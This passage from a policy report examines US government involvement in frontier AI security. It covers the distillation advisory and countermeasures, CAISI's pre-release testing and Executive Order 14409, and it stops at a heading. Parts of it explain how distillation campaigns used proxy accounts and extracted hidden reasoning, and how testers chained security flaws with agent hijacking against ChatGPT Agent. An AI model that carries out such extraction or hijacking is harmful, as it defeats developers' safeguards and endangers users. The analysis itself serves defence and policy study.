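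Government help with vetting staff may be the hardest kind to replace. An employer can check references and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contact with foreign spy agencies. Thiergart and colleagues designed a five-tier system of checks and monitoring that they call the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is enough. If the government does the vetting, it gains influence over whom the company employs on its most important work. Frontier developers recruit researchers from all over the world, and some of the best might refuse to take a check designed to protect defence secrets, or fail it, and the company might never learn why they failed.

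Trump described the joint research as work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Secure AI chips are an obvious candidate for this research. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that buyers have to approach chip makers while the design can still be changed. Government laboratories also have unpublished knowledge of leaking emissions and tampering. A developer that joins may have to share designs with the agencies and perhaps with rivals. If the results are classified, it may be unable to use them in an overseas data centre or explain them to customers.

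Data centres need protection from attackers whom private guards can't be expected to fight. A company can build strong walls and hire a security firm, but it needs the government to provide counterintelligence officers or soldiers. Companies without government contracts also can't get some equipment, such as network encryptors that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than commercial ones, or vetted chips from the government's Trusted Foundry programme. Officials who help to secure a site will want to inspect it and may object to its location, suppliers or foreign investors. If a cloud host owns the building, the host has to agree as well.

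The last item is technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA already offers contractors free services, including a filter that blocks their computers from connecting to internet addresses the agency knows to be hostile. A developer could buy a similar filter, but not one based on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. To use the NSA's filter, the developer would have to send its address lookups through a service that works for the agency, which would reveal something about what its machines do.

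These burdens add up, and they fall on companies that also want to sell to the government, though a security team facing a hostile state might gladly accept all of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the security partnerships and the lucrative contracts as two parts of one strategy by which the government, which can't build frontier models itself, gains leverage over the companies that can. A developer that comes to depend on the NSA for warnings and on the Pentagon for revenue will find it harder to refuse either.

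The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026 without any widely reported announcement of a partnership under section 4(c), and no list of participating companies appears to be public. The agencies may have signed agreements quietly, since Trump did not tell them to announce any. They have been discreet about related work. In August the NSA's deputy director discussed a separate voluntary programme for testing models without saying which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The same month, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

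### The proposed AI security playbook

Members of Congress have tried another way to get some of the NSA's knowledge to developers. A House bill of June 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would require the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft by states and other well-funded attackers. According to PolicyRisk's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, the NSA would map weaknesses in data centres and models, and explain how to detect and respond to hackers and disloyal insiders. It would also identify which parts of a model, and which insights from its development, would help an adversary most if stolen. This could help companies decide what to protect first.

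The NSA would have to consult developers and researchers through interviews, roundtables, document reviews and facility visits. It would also have to give them an unclassified version of the playbook, which would have the same limits as the guidance the agencies already publish.

Senators Todd Young (Republican) and Mark Kelly (Democrat) introduced a companion bill in November 2025. FedScoop also described it as a call for a playbook, but AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) summarises it as an order for "AI security guidance" on weaknesses in AI systems and their supply chains.

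Neither bill appears to have become law on its own. PolicyRisk lists the House bill as introduced, the first legislative stage, and in February 2026 AGORA recorded the Senate bill as not enacted. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 16 June, shows only one enacted AI law, on an unrelated subject. Congress often passes small bills by adding their text to the annual defence or intelligence act, so the NSA may have received the order that way. The agency could also write a playbook without being ordered to.

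### Who confirms a company's level

An auditor could check whether a developer claiming to have reached SL4 had RAND's measures in place, such as guards at the door or the cable that limits outgoing data. But RAND defines the level by its result, which is that most routine state operations would fail, and nobody can observe that directly. A company that has never detected a theft may have excellent defences or an intruder it hasn't noticed. RAND observes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A red team can reveal a weakness by getting in, but its failure doesn't show that a better team would also fail.

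RAND asks for outside checks, including penetration tests by an accredited firm at SL2, an elite external red team at SL3, and, at SL4, compliance with FedRAMP High, a strict US government security standard for cloud services. The developer normally hires the testers and decides how much of their findings to publish. No official body awards the levels. A certificate for a service the developer sells to government may also be weak evidence that the cluster where it trains its next model is secure.

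The SL5 draft would also let the developer accredit its own sites. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms, but assign accreditation to the developer's chief security officer or site security manager. That person knows the site best, but also answers to executives who may want it open by a certain date.

Agency specialists who had worked in a company's data centre under section 4(c) would be better placed than any commercial auditor to judge its defences. They would have good reason not to publish what they found, but they could tell a congressional committee in private whether the defences matched the company's claims. Trump's memorandum doesn't provide for that, and the progress reports required by the playbook bills would cover the NSA's advice, not whether any particular company follows it.

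## Warning developers about copying through the public interface

Even if a developer kept every copy of its model's weights safe, someone could still copy much of what the model can do by asking it questions. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that this was happening on a large scale in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their models largely by this kind of copying, known as distillation, and told American developers how to make it harder. Most warnings from agencies to developers stay private, so this one gives an unusual view of what they contain.

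### How distillation works

Someone who wants to copy a model's programming skill, for instance, first collects many programming problems and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. Software saves each answer with its problem and discards the poor answers. The person then trains a second model, the student, on the remaining pairs, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each problem. After enough examples, the student also gets better at problems that weren't in the collection.

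A few thousand answers from one model can be used to train another. In a small published case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, ending up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, as Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

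A model's intermediate reasoning is more useful to someone copying the model than its final answer. Many models write out long reasoning before they reply, and developers hide most of it from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how hacking skills pass from a teacher model to a student model trained on its output. Students trained on the teacher's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students trained on summaries of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

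The answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. Developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens in total, would cost $50,000. But the student also needs a lot of other training. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that other models' answers matter mainly in post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. The earlier stage, which gives the model its basic abilities, still takes a huge amount of computing power.

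Network security doesn't prevent distillation because the copier uses a working account and pays for answers through the public interface, so there is no break-in to detect. A model trained on those answers also doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards, so it may help with an attack that the original would have refused to assist.

### What the agencies alleged

The White House had made the accusation in general terms in April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described coordinated campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He added that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

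In September the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

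American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly bought it through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller passes a customer's request through an account that seems to belong to someone else and sends back the answer. The agencies also described premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of engineers, and software that switched routes when a developer blocked one.

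The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that official policy encourages distillation, especially to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contains no instruction to distil American models.

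### The evidence and the replies

For each company, the agencies list the models it used and the skills it wanted, but they don't provide the account records or queries behind the list. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models, or they may have got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody would need a false account to use because OpenAI gives away its weights.

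The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but it didn't list distillation from American models among the excluded costs.

Developers have published more figures than the agencies. In February 2026, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying in a memo to a House committee. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days,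 through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI disclosed a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning and said that people associated with Moonshot were at its core. It wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group, and it described the attempts as "not necessarily successful".

These are the companies' own counts from logs that outsiders can't inspect, and the companies have a commercial reason to want action against cheaper rivals. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the advisory came from those logs and how much from intelligence. If the agencies mostly repeated what the developers had told them, the advisory does little to corroborate the developers' disclosures.

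China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation as baseless the next day. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies, and said that American developers also distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives some support for this last claim, reporting that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American developers themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted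 work without permission.

Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their answers to train competing models, while Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K2.5. The ministry called those restrictions unfair and did not specifically answer the allegations about false accounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had earlier denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

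People close to the dispute also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, but a list of queried models isn't enough evidence to establish that.

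### Detecting suspicious accounts

The agencies first advise developers to look for accounts that don't behave like a person's. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the signs include nonstop use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and accounts that act together. OpenAI told Congress in a letter that it also watches for users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of training data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

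Honest customers also do many of these things. A company that sorts its email with a model may run it all night, and a university group comparing models will score thousands of answers. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks, but these burden people who have good reasons for privacy, and a reseller can get around them by recruiting real people to open accounts.

Even a very accurate filter flags many honest users when distillers are rare. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its filter. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests a day, one in 10,000 comes from a distiller, and the filter catches all of those. It would flag 10,000 requests from distillers and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 100,000 from everyone else. Anthropic's true rate may be much lower, and the company doesn't publish the traffic figures needed to work out the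 result. Still, a developer that banned an account after one flagged request would mostly be banning honest customers, so it needs to see a pattern over many requests first.

### Altering the answers

The second recommendation is to make the answers less useful for training. Developers can limit how deeply the model reasons for a suspected distiller, vary its style, or reach a correct answer by different routes, so that a model trained on the answers has no consistent pattern to learn. They can also send the suspect's requests to a weaker model without saying so. For confirmed distillers, the agencies say developers can alter the content of the answers without telling the user. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) called this the most striking part of the advice.

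The method relies on secrecy. A distiller who gets an error message opens another account, but one who gets slightly worse answers may spend months training on them. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a customer who is wrongly given worse answers may never find out, whereas one who is wrongly blocked can complain. If the developer secretly sends an honest engineer to a weaker model, she doesn't get the product she paid for, and she may rely on a mistake that the better model would not have made.

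Distillers may notice altered answers before an ordinary customer does. The agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. A large laboratory can send the same question through several accounts and compare the replies, which an ordinary customer has no reason to do. Altered answers would also mislead outside researchers who test models for safety, since heavy automated testing looks a lot like distillation.

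It is unclear how many developers have followed this advice. Users would notice most of the measures that Anthropic described in October, such as blocked requests, bans and usage caps, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### Comparing notes between companies

The third recommendation is to share intelligence, because distillers spread their requests across so many accounts that a single account may show almost no sign of copying. OpenAI traced 16,000 extraction requests in July to more than 4,000 users, or about four requests each. The Moonshot accounts that Anthropic described averaged about 56 requests over ten days. Both companies could find these campaigns only by linking accounts.

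Each company still sees only its own part of the traffic.

| Who | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Questions and answers on its own service | The same group's requests to rival models, and the customers behind a reseller |
| Cloud host | Accounts, payments and traffic volumes for the models it hosts | Often the content of the requests |
| Aggregator, which gives customers access to many models through one account | One customer's requests to several developers | Requests that the customer sends by other routes |
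| Intelligence agency | Some foreign companies' plans and communications | Developers' logs, unless they share them |

Suppose OpenAI blocks a group of accounts on a Monday and Anthropic sees a burst of new subscriptions that evening. Neither event means much alone. If both companies find the same payment details or unusual wording in the requests, they can be fairly sure that the same group has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and they can establish this without exchanging whole conversations.

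By April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such signs through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the three companies and Microsoft set up in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. The article didn't mention xAI, whose Grok models the agencies list among the targets. OpenAI later gave its findings about the July campaign to the Forum and to government information-sharing channels. The Forum can pass warnings between rivals quickly, but it can't make members share anything or supply what only an intelligence agency knows.

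In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which gives companies a way to share information with the government. It is the finished version of the handbook that CISA had tested with AI companies in its second exercise. The playbook lists what a company should include in a voluntary report about an incident or vulnerability in an AI system, and explains how CISA staff check the report, combine it with others and pass it on. Companies can mark how widely CISA may share what they send. The distillation advisory carries the most open marking, which lets anyone pass it on. The playbook is less suited to distillation than to a break-in, because a distiller may never exploit a flaw in the system.

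### Legal protection for sharing

Companies that share information about customers take three legal risks. The first is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. If the largest American developers jointly decide to refuse customers who are building cheaper models, a court could consider this a boycott. The second is liability to customers, who may sue if a company passes on private data or wrongly labels them as distillers. The third is disclosure of information shared with the government, because journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can withhold confidential business information, but the company may have to argue for withholding it.

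The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces all three risks. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack, for security purposes. Companies that follow its rules are protected from lawsuits over this sharing. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also exempts these exchanges between competitors from antitrust law, and exempts what companies send to the government from public-records requests.

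It may not cover all distillation, however, because Congress excluded from its definition of a cybersecurity threat any action that "solely" breaks a consumer's terms of service. A distiller who pays for an ordinary subscription and trains on the answers may have done only that. Developers have a stronger case when someone uses fraudulent accounts or defeats a technical control to reach hidden reasoning. The antitrust exemption also doesn't cover boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, and a shared list of banned customers could look like both. Developers take less legal risk if they share technical signs of distillation and each decide separately whom to ban.

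Companies also can't count on the Act staying in force. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025, revived it that November until the end of January, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. After that date it applies only if Congress has extended it again, so a company's lawyers have to check before relying on it. If it lapsed, companies sharing new information would lose the special protection from lawsuits and the automatic exemption from public-records requests. Sharing would still be legal, and information shared while the Act was in force would stay protected. Companies could also still cite a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But lawyers would probably want to review more exchanges one by one, and the delay would be a serious handicap against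 a distiller who can change accounts in minutes.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent arrangement, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Other industries have had such centres for years. WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, sent the distillation advisory to its members within two days (*Joint Advisory*, 2026). The AI centre was meant to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, so it might not have focused on the developers' own problems. There is little public sign that it has opened. In September 2026 the agencies were still urging companies to "establish" intelligence sharing across organisations, and they did not name the centre among their three immediate actions.

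### Effects so far

Both developers report large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and said it had turned away significant revenue. In November OpenAI reported that automated attackers in its own tests recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

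Anthropic described its evidence as early, and the company can count only the distillers it recognises. OpenAI's figures come from simulated attacks. Neither result shows that the advisory helped, since OpenAI stopped the July campaign before the agencies published anything.

Safeguards against distillation may be slowing Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because these safeguards had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The same person expected new American limits on overseas computing power to delay the model further. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 in November, built on an older and smaller model.

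Even if developers protect hidden reasoning better, the final answers can still be copied, because every customer has to be able to read them. Some foreign developers have bought records of conversations that legitimate users had with American models. The American developer sees nothing unusual, because the questions came from real customers. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), published six days before the advisory, argued that technical measures alone were unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that broader policies might be needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions in July.

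## Government access to models before release

Government agencies that want to know whether a model is dangerous prefer to find out before its release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. American officials have set up two voluntary schemes for this. Under the first, which began in 2024, developers give unreleased models to the Commerce Department's testers. President Trump ordered the second in June 2026. It gives the NSA the central role and covers only models with advanced hacking capabilities.

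### The testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do and is usually not binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release. It would also work with the companies to study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

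Without access to models before release, officials have to rely on what developers report about them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that developers had good reasons to raise alarms about their latest models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He thought this made it more important for the government to be able to evaluate the models itself.

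CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could do a harmful task if it refuses to try. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

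By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, which didn't list the models or the findings. NIST's announcements described the agreements but didn't include their text, so they don't show how long before release CAISI receives a model, whether a developer may withhold one, or who decides what to publish. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but it didn't say which terms had changed.

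The institute published reports on two early tests, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024. CAISI later published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its weights, so the testers didn't need the company's cooperation. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, in its account of the Journal's story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had also been ordered to take down its May announcement shortly after posting it. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away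 from unsafe Chinese models.

### A flaw that CAISI found

The best-documented result of these agreements concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent an attacker from exploiting the flaws.

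Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

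This is good evidence that government testers can find things a capable company has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since CAISI found the flaws in a product that customers could already use. The testers also needed further work to see that the flaws mattered, and in a short review they might not have done it. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can yield more than a single evaluation before launch. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) briefly confirms that CAISI identified security issues in both companies' systems, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

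### Executive Order 14409

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026), citing the Washington Post, noted that by May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. That month Trump called off the signing of an order on the subject a few hours before the ceremony, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. That version would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June gives it 30 days.

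Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The text doesn't describe the tests. Public benchmarks of this kind test whether a model can, for example, find a flaw in a program or work its way through a practice network. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

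Keeping the tests secret helps keep their answers out of the public internet data that developers use to train models. A model trained on a test's answers gets a misleadingly high score. Secrecy also lets the NSA use tasks that draw on its own secret methods. But a developer that doesn't know the tests can't work out its model's score in advance, and under the order the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

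The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Read literally, the wording gives the Director the job of setting the threshold, but commentators generally think the job includes deciding whether a particular model exceeds it.

Trump did not mention CAISI in the order, although the head of its parent agency, NIST, was among the officials to consult on the overall design. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether CAISI's role was shrinking or only changing. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI policy.

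The same section describes a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Under the order, the period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be before the public does, although some news reports describe it as 30 days before public release.

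Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early to use for defence, for instance by searching their own software for weaknesses. Anthropic had already tried this without an order. Breaking Defense reported that the company held back Claude Mythos, a model with unexpectedly strong hacking skills, and gave a preview to about 150 organisations in cyber defence. Under the order, the developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The order does not set criteria for choosing them.

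Finally, Trump ruled out using Section 3 of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to Section 3, and a clause near the end of the order preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws.

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading agency | CAISI | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
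| Models | Major new models from developers that have signed | Models above a classified threshold |
| Risks | Cyber, biological, chemical and others | Cyber |
| Time of access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model with strong programming skills. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to put it on sale on 1 April.

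In December the developer asks the government whether the model counts as covered, and lets the NSA run its benchmark on an early version. The NSA replies that the score is above the threshold, perhaps without explaining which tests the model passed. The two sides agree on who in government may use the model, for what purposes, and how they will protect it. The developer gives the agencies access on 30 January, 30 days before the banks are due to get it.

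In February, government testers discover that the model can break into a common type of industrial controller. The developer trains the model to refuse more requests of this kind and adds a filter. The developer and the government also agree to make the controller's manufacturer and several electricity companies trusted partners. These companies get the model on 1 March and have a month to find and repair weaknesses in their equipment before the public can buy access. The developer chose to allow that month, since Trump set no minimum interval between the partners' access and public sale. He set only a maximum for the government's own access, so the developer could have offered the agencies a week.

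If the developer had declined to take part, it could have released the model on its own schedule without penalty under the order. The NSA could still have assessed the model, at the latest when it went on sale. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, summed this up in a post that Breaking Defense quoted: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label carries no legal duties under the order, but if it became known, some customers might avoid the model as dangerous and others might take the label as proof of quality.

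If the developer takes part and the NSA decides in late February that the model is too dangerous to release, the agency can explain why and ask for stronger safeguards, fewer partners or a delay, but it can't use the order to stop the release. The developer may still hesitate to refuse these requests, because it may want government contracts and because officials have other legal powers. In June 2026, for example, officials used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

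OpenAI faced a similar choice that month, before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release, and called this the first request of its kind. The model had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, Fortune (2026) reported.

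OpenAI complied but said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. The administration dropped the limits about two weeks later. A White House official then denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The order did not require permission, but in practice OpenAI had waited until the government stopped objecting.

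### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Trusted partners that search their software with a powerful model may find more flaws than they can repair. Several may also report the same flaw to the same small team of programmers. Trump therefore told the Treasury, in Section 2 of the order, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July with the NSA, CISA, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wished to join.

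The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches so companies don't duplicate work, and to check that reported flaws are real. It also has to help distribute patches and decide which repairs are most urgent. A flaw in software that runs hospital equipment, for instance, should come before one in a rarely used game.

A list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an intruder, so the clearinghouse would need strong protection. The NSA also exploits software flaws to enter foreign networks, and Trump included no rule about whether the agency may use the ones that companies report. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

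### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies present agreed to the arrangement.

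The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the meetings didn't know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments might count as trusted partners. Companies in the meetings could not take the document away, scan it or photograph it, and were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

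Outsiders therefore know about the framework's contents only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered model has to be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework reportedly defines neither of these terms clearly. One source later described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

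During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. A group of officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review, although the NSA Director still decides which models are covered. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the released version but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

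The rule would also limit employees' access to the models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule could hinder developers, who use their newest models for their own research and programming. It would also address a risk that tests before release usually miss: a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. An unreleased OpenAI model was among those involved in that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

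### Access to "all the models"

The NSA wants access to more than the covered models. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said on 27 August that it wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access, DiMolfetta reported. Kosiba mentioned many conversations with frontier developers but didn't say whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased system.

NSA "access" to a model could mean using it through the developer's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it before release. In the first two cases the agency is mainly a customer that wants better tools, and according to the New York Times it was already trying out a version of Mythos on American military networks. Only testing before release is part of the review, and Kosiba's remarks don't show that the review had begun.

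In December, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei made the much stronger claim, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Most of the article is about encryption, and the claim about rejected models takes up only a few lines, with no named source, model, company or date.

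VandeHei had spent the week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco, and he may well have heard this from someone who knew. But "several models" could include the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public. If there were others, the developers could have agreed to hold them back, which would be compatible with the order. If the NSA required them to do so, that would be hard to reconcile with the ban on licensing in Section 3, unless officials used powers from another law. The claim remains an unconfirmed report by a single outlet, though a statement from one of the developers or testimony to Congress could settle this.

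### The NSA as author and judge

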